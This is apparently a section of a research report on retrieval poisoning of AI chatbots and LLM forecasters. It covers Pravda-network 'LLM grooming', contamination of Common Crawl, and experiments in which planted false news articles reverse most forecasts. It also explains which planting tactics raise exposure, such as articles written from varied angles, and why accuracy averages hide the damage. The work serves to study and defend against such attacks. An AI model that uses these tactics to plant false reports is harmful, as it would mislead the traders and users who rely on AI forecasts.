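Simpler questions produced fewer errors. In *AI and Elections*, the nonprofit States United describes collecting 497 AI answers to basic questions in six states in the autumn of 2025. CyberScoop reports that 6.9% of the answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT contained verifiable errors.

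| Audit | Questions | What the headline rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | News, in 14 languages | At least one significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten false claims, each asked three ways | Answer repeats the claim | 35% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 state-backed falsehoods, each asked two ways | No clear debunking | About 25% |
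| States United, 2025, reported by CyberScoop | Basic questions about voting | Verifiable factual error | 7–8% |
| IFPG, October 2026, reported by NPR | Real voters' questions | Clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Forum AI, 2026, reported by AFP | Election questions | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |
| Washington Post, 2026, reported by Wilkins | Voter guide for an exact address | No congressional district found | 48% |

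None of these rates estimates how often everyday answers are false. NewsGuard's tests most resemble the experiments on trading agents because they use false claims that are already circulating. The tests are less controlled, since nobody knows which pages each chatbot read. The election audits mostly measure outdated and careless answers, which can occur without anyone trying to deceive the chatbot.

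### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether propagandists are successfully targeting language models or the models simply repeat whatever they find on neglected topics. The argument centres on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. The sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than producing original reporting, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). An audit text in the AI Incident Database puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024.

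Few people seem to read these sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them. The sites publish a lot for so few readers, which is a main reason to suspect that their intended audience is software. In Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who first described the practice call it "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

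NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported in March 2025 that 33% of the answers repeated them. In August, six of ten chatbots repeated an invented quotation in which Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder adds that by then Copilot had stopped quoting the Pravda sites directly but was citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

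Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that chatbots repeat false reports because reliable coverage is lacking, a gap they call a data void. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure details in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

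Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were responses to the NewsGuard questions or the obscure ones. None of the 96 answers about the three widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site.

This is good evidence that reliable coverage protects chatbots, but much weaker evidence against deliberate seeding. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming worked, the citations would appear across all kinds of questions. But flooding the web with false stories should work best where there is little competition, so deliberate seeding and a lack of reliable coverage both predict citations on obscure topics. An invented story also creates its own gap in coverage, since reliable outlets have no reason to cover an event that didn't happen. Germain's page was deliberately planted and was also the only coverage of its subject. Lawfare argues that each explanation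 is right in some cases, which seems more plausible than either alone.

Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Only four of the false answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim. The other 17 must have relied on other pages, the model's memory, or the premise of the question. Counting citations therefore can't settle how much influence the network has.

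Copilot's citations were a concern even when its conclusions were right. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the site as one side of conflicting reports.

Evidence from the later NPR test fits the combined explanation. NPR found that Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

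### Propaganda in training data

Most of the dispute concerns pages that chatbots find by searching. A developer can block a website from search results, but it is much harder to remove what a model has already learned from that site in training. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These are a tiny share of the roughly two billion items in each monthly release, but they could matter for subjects that few other pages cover.

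To test whether models absorb such material, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles and let it continue them. The model completed an article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But Llama could not reproduce material from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a model won't necessarily memorize text that has been archived. Developers filter and deduplicate the archive before training.

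DFRLab's claim that the training data is "already compromised" goes further than the experiment supports. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test could not show whether any model had learned from them. A model that can finish an RT article from its opening may also reject the same claim when asked whether it is true. A better test would be to ask a newer model, with web search turned off, about claims found only on Pravda sites.

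## Planted articles in forecasting systems: how often they are found and believed

A planted article changes a forecast only if the forecaster retrieves it and the model relies on it. Audits of public chatbots can rarely establish which pages a chatbot read before it answered. In two 2026 experiments, researchers supplied the news archive and added false articles to it, so they could follow each article from the archive to the forecast.

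### The two experiments

Lu and Zhang used 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, two thirds of them from Polymarket. Their archive held 17.4 million English-language articles from about 10,600 publishers. For each question, a forecaster could retrieve only articles collected in the 60 days before the forecast date.

They tested three versions of Halawi and colleagues' pipeline, all built on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The standard version used Qwen2.5-7B and read up to ten articles per question. A cautious version used the same model but read at most five articles, and its instructions stressed that most such questions resolve No. The third version used Hermes 3, a model from a different family.

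A language model wrote one to ten false articles for each question, all supporting the same answer, and Lu and Zhang added them to the archive. The reversal rate, which their paper calls the flip rate, is the share of forecasts originally on the other side of 0.5 that moved to the articles' side.

Forecasts also change for other reasons. When Lu and Zhang ran the standard version twice with nothing added, 12% of its forecasts switched sides. They also tested the effect of extra reading alone, using placebo articles that covered each topic even-handedly.

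Zhang and Stadie tested newer models on newer events. Their 183 stock questions ask for a predicted return, such as Disney's over the next five days. A forecast is reversed when a predicted gain becomes a loss, or vice versa. The other 308 questions come from prediction markets and ForecastBench and cover sports, politics and economic releases. They built nine small archives, each with two weeks of real news from 2026 split into roughly 3,000 to 4,500 passages. Each question had one false article.

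The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Every experiment used the last three. The forecasters ranged from simple ones that make one forecast from a few passages to rebuilt versions of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system.

Zhang and Stadie tested each false article in two ways. In the first, which we call the reading test, they placed the article at the top of the forecaster's input to see how the model responded. In the second, the search test, they added the article to the archive and let the forecaster search as usual. The search test also measures exposure, the share of runs in which the article reaches the model's input.

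### How often forecasters found the article

On stock questions, a forecaster that made a single dense search found the planted article in 2% of runs, compared with 15% for a hybrid search. Many genuine articles about a company may be about as close in meaning to the query as the planted one, but keyword matching and re-ranking rank an article about exactly that company and event higher. The hybrid search's rate ranged from 7% to 29% across the four two-week periods, so it also depends on what other news is in the archive.

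On 60 stock questions, two multi-agent systems, AIA and the Grok system, found the planted article 88% and 90% of the time, compared with 17% for a single hybrid search. All three used the same search tool, but the multi-agent systems used it repeatedly with differently worded queries, and an article that ranks tenth for one query can rank first for another. For example, one agent might look up Disney's earnings, another its film releases and another its legal disputes.

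If each search had an independent 17% chance of finding the article, at least one of 12 searches would find it 89% of the time. AIA's ten agents can make up to 60 searches between them, so exposure near 90% is unsurprising even if many of the searches overlap.

Similar arithmetic explains why the variety of planted articles matters more than their number. Putting eight versions of the same article in the archive instead of one raised exposure only from 21% to 28%, which is within the margin of error. Near-copies rank high for the same queries, so they mostly displace each other in the search results.

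In a separate comparison on 44 questions, four articles with the same angle left exposure at 25%. Four articles that covered the invented event from different angles, such as the company's earnings or the wider economy, raised it to 59%. That is fairly close to the 68% expected if the forecaster had an independent 25% chance of finding each article and needed to find at least one. Varied articles can also make a single invented event seem widely reported.

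Exposure on prediction-market questions was similar, at 28% for a single hybrid search and 92% for AIA. But it was only 5% on questions about whether a price would be above a certain level, because the archives held many genuine price reports that ranked higher than the planted ones.

By contrast, Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved 84% of the planted articles, although they also used dense search and their archive was far larger. One likely reason is that their pipeline made six searches and kept the 20 closest articles, while Zhang and Stadie's dense forecaster made one search and kept five passages. Lu and Zhang's planted articles also often closely restated the question's subject. A large archive therefore offers little protection if the forecaster runs several searches and keeps many articles, and the planted article closely matches the question.

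The relevance filter made the problem worse because the model that rated articles favored planted ones, giving them an average of 5.8 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. After five planted articles went into the archive, the standard version, which could keep up to ten articles, kept 4.1 of the planted ones on average, and the cautious version, which could keep up to five, kept 3.7. The cautious version forecast better on clean news, but the planted articles changed its forecasts more than the standard version's.

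We don't know how closely these exposure rates match those of the commercial systems. Zhang and Stadie did not test on the live web, because they would have had to publish false financial news. Their rebuilt systems searched frozen archives without the companies' own ranking methods. The original AIA Forecaster searches what Alur and colleagues describe as high-quality news sources, which might exclude some planted reports. According to Bastani and colleagues, xAI's system could also search posts on X, which could let in more false reports.

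Neither experiment included Cassi's system, which led ForecastBench in July 2026 according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Cassi filters its search results for relevance and recency, but a recent planted report about the question could pass both filters.

Developers can't easily avoid the problem by searching less. In a test on 64 live markets, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. In another of their tests, letting the model choose its own follow-up searches instead of using a fixed set of queries improved the score from 0.117 to 0.114. A developer worried about planted reports might reasonably give up that small gain, but giving up search altogether would make the forecasts far too inaccurate.

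### How often models believed it

In the reading test, the planted article reversed 82% of opposing stock forecasts and 74% of opposing market forecasts. The rate was 88% for politics, 83% for economic releases and 51% for sports. Zhang and Stadie don't explain why the rate was lower for sports. Perhaps it's because a single piece of team news rarely settles who will win a match, whereas a political report can almost settle a question about what a government will do.

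No model reliably resisted the planted articles. On stock questions, the reversal rate ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. On market questions, all four models tested had reversal rates between 73% and 77%.

Some reversals would have happened without the planted article. When Zhang and Stadie re-ran a simple forecaster with nothing added, 17% of opposing stock forecasts reversed, since many predicted returns are close to zero. For market questions, the reversal rate was 5% when the search had not found the planted article.

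Zhang and Stadie compared the planted article with a placebo, a genuine article in the same position. A genuine article has no intended direction, so they counted any change in the decision that a user would read from the forecast. On stock questions, the planted article changed 64% of decisions and the genuine article changed 22%. On market questions, the figures were 52% and 17%. The genuine articles had about a third of the effect, and some of that was noise, since re-running a simple forecaster with no new article changed 18% of its stock decisions.

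This comparison shows that not just any extra document would have had the same effect. It doesn't show that models trust false news more than true news, because the genuine articles were ordinary stories that the search had left out, while the planted ones reported events invented to bear directly on the question. A real event of the same importance should change many forecasts too. The planted articles also had to pass checks that favoured persuasive ones, so cruder fake articles would probably have less effect.

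The Disney question shows how a planted event affects a model's reasoning. Without the planted article, seven of the Grok system's eight runs predicted a gain over the next five days, and the average forecast was +1.4%. Zhang and Stadie then added an article about an invented $2.5 billion fine from the US Federal Trade Commission. The system's own search found the article, seven of the eight runs predicted a loss, and the average fell to −2.4%. One run listed the fine first among several risks, ahead of a European patent ruling and extreme heat in Florida that was hurting attendance at Disney's parks.

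Reading more articles reduced the planted article's effect. In the reading test, AIA reversed 54% of the stock forecasts that had opposed the planted article and the Grok design reversed 60%, compared with 80% for the simple forecasters using the same three models. An agent in AIA or the Grok design read about 22 passages, while a simple forecaster read five, so the planted article was a smaller part of the agent's evidence. Averaging the agents helped much less, as the planted article changed 39% of the individual AIA agents' decisions and 34% of the final ones.

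Even this protection depended on the model. With Grok 4.20, the reversal rate was 96% for AIA, 93% for the Grok design and 97% for a single forecast.

The next table shows how often each forecaster found the planted article in the search test, and what share of all opposing forecasts reversed, whether or not the forecaster had found the article.

| Questions | Single hybrid search: found | Single hybrid search: reversed | AIA: found | AIA: reversed | Grok system: found | Grok system: reversed |
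|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

On stock questions, the figure is 33% for both AIA and a single search, but for different reasons. About 20% of the single search's opposing forecasts reversed even when it had not found the article, so most of its 33% is random variation. AIA found the article in most runs, so most of its 33% is due to the article. The politics figures are clearer because market forecasts vary less between runs. On politics questions, the more thorough systems were at least twice as likely to end up agreeing with the planted article. The Grok system ran on Grok 4.20 and AIA on the other three models, so we can't tell from the table which design is safer.

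Zhang and Stadie repeated the reading test on ForecastBench questions about 37 companies. The simple forecasters reversed 72% of opposing forecasts about the next seven days and 54% of those about the next 30 days, perhaps because the models expected the effect of a single event to fade.

A third team, Sarfati and colleagues, got a similar result with a different model, an 8-billion-parameter forecaster. They gave it one misleading article on each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions, mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence on 15%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning it on 2.5%. Someone reading the model's reasoning would therefore usually see that the article had influenced the forecast, but would still have to know that the article was false.

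### One article or ten

In Lu and Zhang's experiment, one planted article in favour of Yes reversed 56% of the standard version's opposing forecasts. Three articles reversed 70%, five reversed 74% and ten reversed 89%. The average forecast rose by 0.13 with one article and by 0.27 with ten, so the nine additional articles together added about as much as the first.

The reversal rates seem more dramatic than the changes in probability because many forecasts were already close to 0.5. The standard version's average forecast was 0.49 before the attack. A rise of 0.13 moves a forecast of 0.40 above 0.5 but leaves one of 0.15 well below it.

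Some forecasts changed a lot. One question was whether Tether, the company behind a widely used digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025, which it did not. The market put the chance at 9%, and the standard version put it at 15%. After five planted articles about missing reserves and regulatory findings, the standard version's forecast rose to 95%.

When given news, all three versions also had worse Brier scores than the 0.127 a program would get by always giving the base rate. Market prices scored 0.074. Forecasters with so little skill may be unusually easy to sway, so Lu and Zhang's exact rates probably don't apply to today's leading systems, though Zhang and Stadie's results show that those systems share the basic weakness.

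### Why more documents raised the forecasts

Small models raise their forecasts when they read more news, even when all of it is genuine. On Lu and Zhang's 500 questions, the standard version gave an average probability of 0.33 without news and 0.49 with it, although only 15% of the events happened. A likely reason is that journalists write about things that might happen. A question about whether China will lift its ban on Bitcoin brings up articles discussing that possibility, and few outlets report that nothing has changed. A model that treats every relevant article as evidence for Yes will raise its forecast as it reads more of them.

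Lu and Zhang also report that the average forecast rose from 0.20 on questions with no retrieved documents to 0.46 on those with three to five. That comparison probably overstates the drift, because events that nobody writes about may be less likely to happen. The difference between 0.33 and 0.49 is better evidence, since it compares the same questions with and without news. The cautious version, which was instructed that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen, averaged 0.39.

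Because of the drift, planted articles should be judged against the placebo. The placebo, five balanced articles, moved 30% of the standard version's No forecasts to Yes, but only 17% of its Yes forecasts to No. Five planted articles for Yes reversed 74% of No forecasts, 44 percentage points more than the placebo. Five for No reversed 62% of Yes forecasts, 45 points more. After allowing for the drift, planted articles were therefore about equally effective in both directions. Lu and Zhang did not run a placebo with a single article, so we can't make the same correction to the 56%.

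Small models also have trouble with a series of genuine updates. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), the EvolveCast paper, tested models with only the latest news item and with every item since the question opened. The longer history did not consistently improve results, and the models often changed their forecasts when human forecasters had not.

### The publisher's name

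Lu and Zhang labelled the same planted articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. The forecast rose by an average of 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively, so the label made almost no difference.

The pipeline may be partly responsible. The forecasting model read bullet-point summaries of the articles, written under instructions to include observations, data and predictions rather than sources, so the summaries may often have left out the publisher's name. If so, the test shows that the publisher makes no difference in this kind of pipeline, but not that the model would disregard a name it could see.

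Models use source labels in some situations. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting descriptions of a fictional person, organization or event, each attributed to a different kind of source. Overall, the models trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media users least. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

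Often, no other source directly contradicts a planted report about an invented event. A model that would prefer a news agency to a blog when they disagree may still accept the blog when it is the only source. The effect of repetition also suggests that a reputable outlet's denial might not stop a model from believing a false claim if several less reputable sources carried it.

### Asking the model to check

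Zhang and Stadie also showed 975 passages to four models, one passage at a time, and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the planted passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The false alarm rate ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. The events took place after the models' training, so the models could not check them from memory, and the test did not let them search for confirmation.

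A flag is therefore weak evidence that a passage is false. In a set of five passages with one planted, we would expect the models to flag the planted passage and about two of the four genuine ones, so 35% of the flagged passages would be false. If one passage in a thousand were planted, about one flag in 470 would be correct.

When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, so they did detect something unusual about the planted articles. But a forecasting system isn't normally told how many of its articles are false, if any.

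Only 4% to 6% of the models' explanations included unprompted doubts about whether the invented event was real. The event was the main stated reason for 95% of the simple forecasts and about 80% of those by individual AIA agents and Grok runs.

AIA's supervisor flagged problems with planted articles more often. In 29% of runs with a planted article, it noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. However, its forecast replaces the agents' average only when it reports high confidence, which happened in 10 of 300 runs in the reading test and 15 of 180 in the search test. In the search test, 11 of the 15 replacements moved the forecast towards the planted article, and the supervisor's own searches had found the article in all 11.

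Alur and colleagues had a good reason to limit the supervisor. When a model read all ten forecasts and wrote its own, it scored 0.117, worse than the plain average's 0.114, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Extra searches and the high-confidence rule improved the score to 0.1125. But a supervisor that doubts a reported event is unlikely to be highly confident in a different forecast, so the rule discards the kind of doubt that would help against planted reports. Lowering the confidence threshold might not help, given how often the supervisor moved the forecast towards the false article when it did intervene.

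*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports a similar gap in other systems that answer from retrieved documents. Models that detected contradictory evidence often failed to handle it safely, and the gap was wider in larger models. Instructions to be more careful helped the models detect the problem but often made their answers less safe.

### How far a sound reasoner should move

Forecasters have to act on some unconfirmed reports, so a high reversal rate doesn't prove that a model reasons badly. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in light of evidence, gives us something to compare it with. It is easiest to use with odds:

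odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is to appear if the event is coming than if it isn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a certain kind of article appears in 50% of cases where such an event is coming and 2% of cases where it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 25. A single article of this kind raises the odds to 25 to 9, so the forecaster would be correct to move from 10% to 74% after reading it.

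Now suppose somebody also plants such reports on one question in eleven, whether or not the event is coming. A report then appears in about 55% of cases where the event is coming and 11% of cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls to 5, which puts the odds of the event at 5 to 9 and its probability at 36%. The forecast should therefore stay below 0.5, even if the text of the article is the same.

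The right response therefore depends on how common planted reports are, which a model can't determine from the article itself. Every article tested in these experiments was planted, so following it was always a mistake, but the models had no information showing this. If planted reports are very rare in practice, some of the reversals may have been reasonable given the evidence the models had.

The models' treatment of repeated reports is harder to defend. The Tether forecast rose from 15% to 95%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 108. Five independent reports would justify that rise if each had a ratio of about 2.5. But if all five came from the same author, a sound reasoner who knew this would count them roughly as one, and a single ratio of 2.5 would raise the forecast to about 31%.

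*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built this idea into a forecaster. A language model estimates a starting probability, then judges each piece of evidence without seeing the others. A fixed formula combines these judgements using Bayes' theorem. The system groups items that share a source and keeps one from each group, so five articles quoting the same report count once. This improved most measures of accuracy and calibration on ordinary evidence. It might also limit the effect of repeated planted reports, but only if the system recognised their common source, and it would still count a single planted report in full.

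*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that all the models tested seemed to change their beliefs too little, although larger models followed the theorem more closely. The planted-article experiments don't show that language models overreact to evidence in general.

Models also discount second-hand claims slightly. *Hearsay or Fact?* gave models new information about everyday situations, either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said". The hearsay wording reduced the average change in probability by 2 to 9 percentage points in 13 of 15 tests. Depending on the model, new information moved the probability by 16 to 29 points on average, so the discount was fairly small. The study doesn't specify how large the discount should have been. A planted news report usually states the event as fact, so it wouldn't trigger even this discount.

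A sound reasoner would also look for other coverage. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 that a report of a $2.5 billion fine is genuine. If it is genuine, a search has a 90% chance of finding another outlet that reports the fine. If it is invented, the search will find none. A search that finds nothing therefore cuts the odds to 1 to 1, and the chance that the report is genuine falls from 91% to 50%.

AIA's supervisor flagged this kind of evidence when it noted that an event was missing from other coverage. In archives of a few thousand passages, though, a genuine story might also appear only once. Missing coverage should be a stronger warning on the open web, where a real fine of that size would appear in many places, unless whoever planted the false report published it from several angles.

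## What planted articles do to accuracy and confidence

A planted article can reverse most of the forecasts that contradicted it without lowering the forecaster's average accuracy. On Zhang and Stadie's 183 stock questions, simple forecasters predicted the right direction 48% of the time with clean news and 52% of the time with a planted article at the top of their input. The difference is within the margin of error, so someone who checked only these averages would conclude that the articles did no harm.

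### Accuracy follows the planted article

Zhang and Stadie chose each article's direction in advance, without knowing the outcome. The direction proved wrong on 87 questions, where accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and right on 96, where it rose from 46% to 86%. The weighted average is

(87 × 14.9% + 96 × 86.0%) / 183 = 52.2%.

The forecasters agreed with the article about 85% of the time whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy depended on how often the planter was right, which was 96 times out of 183, or 52.5%. If they followed the planter just as closely, their accuracy would rise to about 65% with a planter who was right 70% of the time and fall to about 36% with one who was right 30% of the time.

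Average accuracy stayed level partly because the forecasters did no better than chance even with clean news, which is unsurprising for stock returns over a few days. A forecaster that was normally right 70% of the time would drop to roughly 50% if it began following articles that were right half the time. Average accuracy would probably fall on the prediction-market questions, because most planted articles there argued against the side that the market price favoured, and that side usually proves right.

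The 37 companies from ForecastBench showed a similar split. Accuracy fell from 51% to 27% when the article was wrong and rose from 59% to 88% when it was right, while average accuracy barely changed, from 55% to 56%. The operator of a forecasting system wouldn't know which articles were false, so they would see only the average.

### Why an attack can improve a Brier score

Lu and Zhang measured harm with the Brier score, where lower is better. Their cautious forecaster scored 0.184 with clean news. Five planted articles per question that argued against its original forecast worsened the score to 0.372. When the planted articles all argued for No, the score improved slightly, to 0.177.

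The improvement came from the mix of questions, 85% of which resolved No. The cautious forecaster's average forecast of 0.39 was far too high, and the articles for No pulled it down. We can separate this effect from the articles' other effects because a Brier score is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors across questions. The table shows both parts, calculated from Lu and Zhang's published averages.

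| Articles added | Average forecast | Brier score | Due to the average being too high | Due to variation in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
| Five balanced | 0.46 | 0.227 | 0.096 | 0.131 |
| Five for Yes | 0.68 | 0.432 | 0.281 | 0.151 |
| Five for No | 0.31 | 0.177 | 0.027 | 0.150 |

The articles supporting Yes and those supporting No increased the last part by almost the same amount. This part grows when forecasts become more extreme or less closely related to the outcomes, and the published figures don't show which happened. Either way, the articles supporting No did damage that the better average concealed. The balanced articles did most of their harm by raising the average forecast.

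An average score can hide a large error on one question. Five planted articles raised the standard forecaster's probability that Tether would become insolvent from 0.15 to 0.95. Tether remained solvent, so the squared error rose about 40-fold, from 0.15² = 0.0225 to 0.95² = 0.9025. Averaged over 500 questions, that increase adds less than 0.002 to the Brier score. If Tether had become insolvent, the same articles would have cut the squared error from 0.7225 to 0.0025, and the attack would have appeared to improve the forecaster.

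### Which measure shows the harm

Accuracy measures only whether a forecast is on the right side, so it doesn't capture overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster with no skill answers 0.5 to every question, and planted articles then push its answers to 0.9 or 0.1, in the right direction half the time. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, but its Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.41. Zhang and Stadie's stock forecasts were predicted returns, which have no Brier score, but their average absolute error also grew, by 0.27 percentage points on returns of a few percent.

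A drop in accuracy is a reasonable warning sign when the planted articles are usually wrong and the forecaster is usually right. The Brier score can also reveal harm from articles that are right half the time, if they make the forecasts overconfident. Neither measure is reliable when the articles push forecasts towards the more common outcome. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score together with calibration and the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes even more heavily. Together they give a fuller picture of accuracy, but all three still depend on whether the planter happened to be right.

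Profits can also hide the effect of planted articles. Yan and colleagues warn that their fixed-sequence trading agent earned steady returns even though fake stories influenced its decisions.

The reversal rate compares each forecast with a clean forecast on the same question, so it doesn't depend on the outcome. It shows how much control the planter has, once we allow for forecasts that would reverse in a repeat run anyway. Researchers can measure it because they know which article to leave out, but an operator usually doesn't know this.

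### Shorter and longer forecasts

Both the simple forecasters and the larger systems were harder to sway at thirty days than at seven. The simple forecasters' reversal rate on the ForecastBench questions fell from 72% to 54%. The rebuilt AIA Forecaster's rate fell from 53% to 38%, and the Grok system's from 95% to 39%, although the margin of error on the 39% figure is more than 20 points either way.

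Besides expecting the effect of a single event to fade, the models may predict larger returns over a month than over a week, so the same bad news is less likely to turn a predicted gain into a loss. Lu and Zhang's results only weakly support an effect of time. Articles aimed against the forecast reversed 53% of forecasts on Metaculus questions, which tend to run longer, and 72% on Polymarket questions. But there were only 57 Metaculus questions, and they also had more detailed rules.

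In practice, short forecasts have a further disadvantage, because people may act on them before anyone has denied the false report.

### Two invented stories that contradict each other

Someone might also plant conflicting articles to make a forecaster too uncertain to be useful. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 stock questions by adding two invented reports that pointed in opposite directions. They counted a forecast as too small to act on if it was below a set threshold, such as a return of 1.5 percentage points over five days.

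With clean news, 68% of forecasts were too small to act on. One planted article reduced that share to 30%, and adding a second that contradicted it left the share at 31%. The typical forecast was 1.9 times as large as with clean news. The forecast took the first article's side 86% of the time when it was alone, but only 44% of the time when both were present. The planter therefore no longer controlled the direction of the forecasts, but the forecasts were still large.

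In one question, the model had to forecast Texas Instruments' return over the next five days. Without planted articles, it forecast a gain of 0.6%. Zhang and Stadie then added two invented articles, one about an $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple and the other about a $2.3 billion government lawsuit over price-fixing. The model forecast a gain of 4.0% when the deal was listed first and a loss of 6.5% when the lawsuit was. This case is unusually clear. On average, swapping the order changed the share of forecasts in the first article's direction by only 9 percentage points.

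When both articles were present, 83% of the models' written rationales mentioned the conflict between them, but none of the 614 rationales expressed uncertainty about the forecast's direction. Rationales that mentioned the conflict were just as likely as the others to come with a forecast large enough to act on.

The answer format may explain part of this. The prompt required a single predicted return with two or three sentences of explanation, did not allow the model to refuse to give a number, and had no field for confidence. Still, a model could have answered "flat" or given a number close to zero, which would be a sensible response to two opposing reports of similar weight.

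In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models factual questions, each with one correct passage, then added two passages supporting a wrong answer. The models' average stated confidence hardly changed, but it predicted much less accurately whether their answers were right. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

Averaging several agents helped somewhat, because agents that picked opposite sides partly cancelled each other out. With both articles present, the AIA Forecaster took the first article's side in 53% of its forecasts, and 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on. It was more cautious than with one planted article, when 54% were too small to act on, but less cautious than with clean news, when 76% were.

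Zhang and Stadie also added three articles that told the same false story. They used 83 questions on which the clean forecast was large and opposed the articles. Three articles reversed 76% of these forecasts, the same share as one article. Only 11% of the forecasts became too small to act on, so most reversed and were still large enough to act on.

### Acting on a single forecast

An unchanged average doesn't protect someone who relies on a single forecast. Suppose a trader had used the Tether forecast when the market price was 9 cents. The Kelly rule, a standard formula for sizing bets, would put (p − q)/(1 − q) of the trader's money on Yes, where p is the forecast and q is the price. The trader would bet about 7% of the money with the clean forecast of 0.15, and about 95% with the forecast of 0.95 that followed the planted articles. Both bets lose, and the second loses nearly everything.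 Few traders would follow the formula that far, but anyone who bets more on confident forecasts would also lose more.

Confidence can be misleading even without planted articles. Sarfati and colleagues studied a small forecaster that was right 70% of the time when it reported 93% confidence. A user would do better to find the event that the forecast is based on and check whether it happened.

### What a benchmark average can detect

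A benchmark average is unlikely to reveal an attack on a few questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models without retrieval on about 1,500 resolved Polymarket questions each, which gave a margin of error of roughly 0.01 on the Brier score. An attacker would have to do as much damage as in the Tether case on about 17 of those questions to move the average by that amount. Comparing two runs on the same questions would be more sensitive, but the operator would need one run known to be free of planted articles.

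Scores are also hard to compare across benchmarks. The four Claude models in that study scored between 0.183 and 0.192, about the same as Lu and Zhang's cautious forecaster on clean news. But the Claude models beat a constant forecast of the base rate, which scored 0.216 on their questions, while Lu and Zhang's forecaster did much worse than the constant forecast for its questions, which scored 0.127. Switching to a different mix of questions could therefore change an operator's score more than many attacks would.

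### Whether a planted article could move a market price

Zhang and Stadie, like Lu and Zhang, measured how false articles changed forecasts. Neither team published its false articles or moved a live market, so any effect on prices is an inference. A planted article could move a price only if enough traders acted on forecasts that relied on it and other traders failed to correct the price.

Similar errors across models make the first condition more plausible. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction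 Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running the same model in a simulated market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Spiro's test included no planted articles, but a false report that all the models retrieved would probably make their errors even more alike.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside random traders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the models' share of traders grew. When every model read the same misleading commentary, the pricing error rose with their share, reaching five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were models. However, the commentary appeared in every round and included an instruction to trade on a lower value, so it was much stronger than one planted article.

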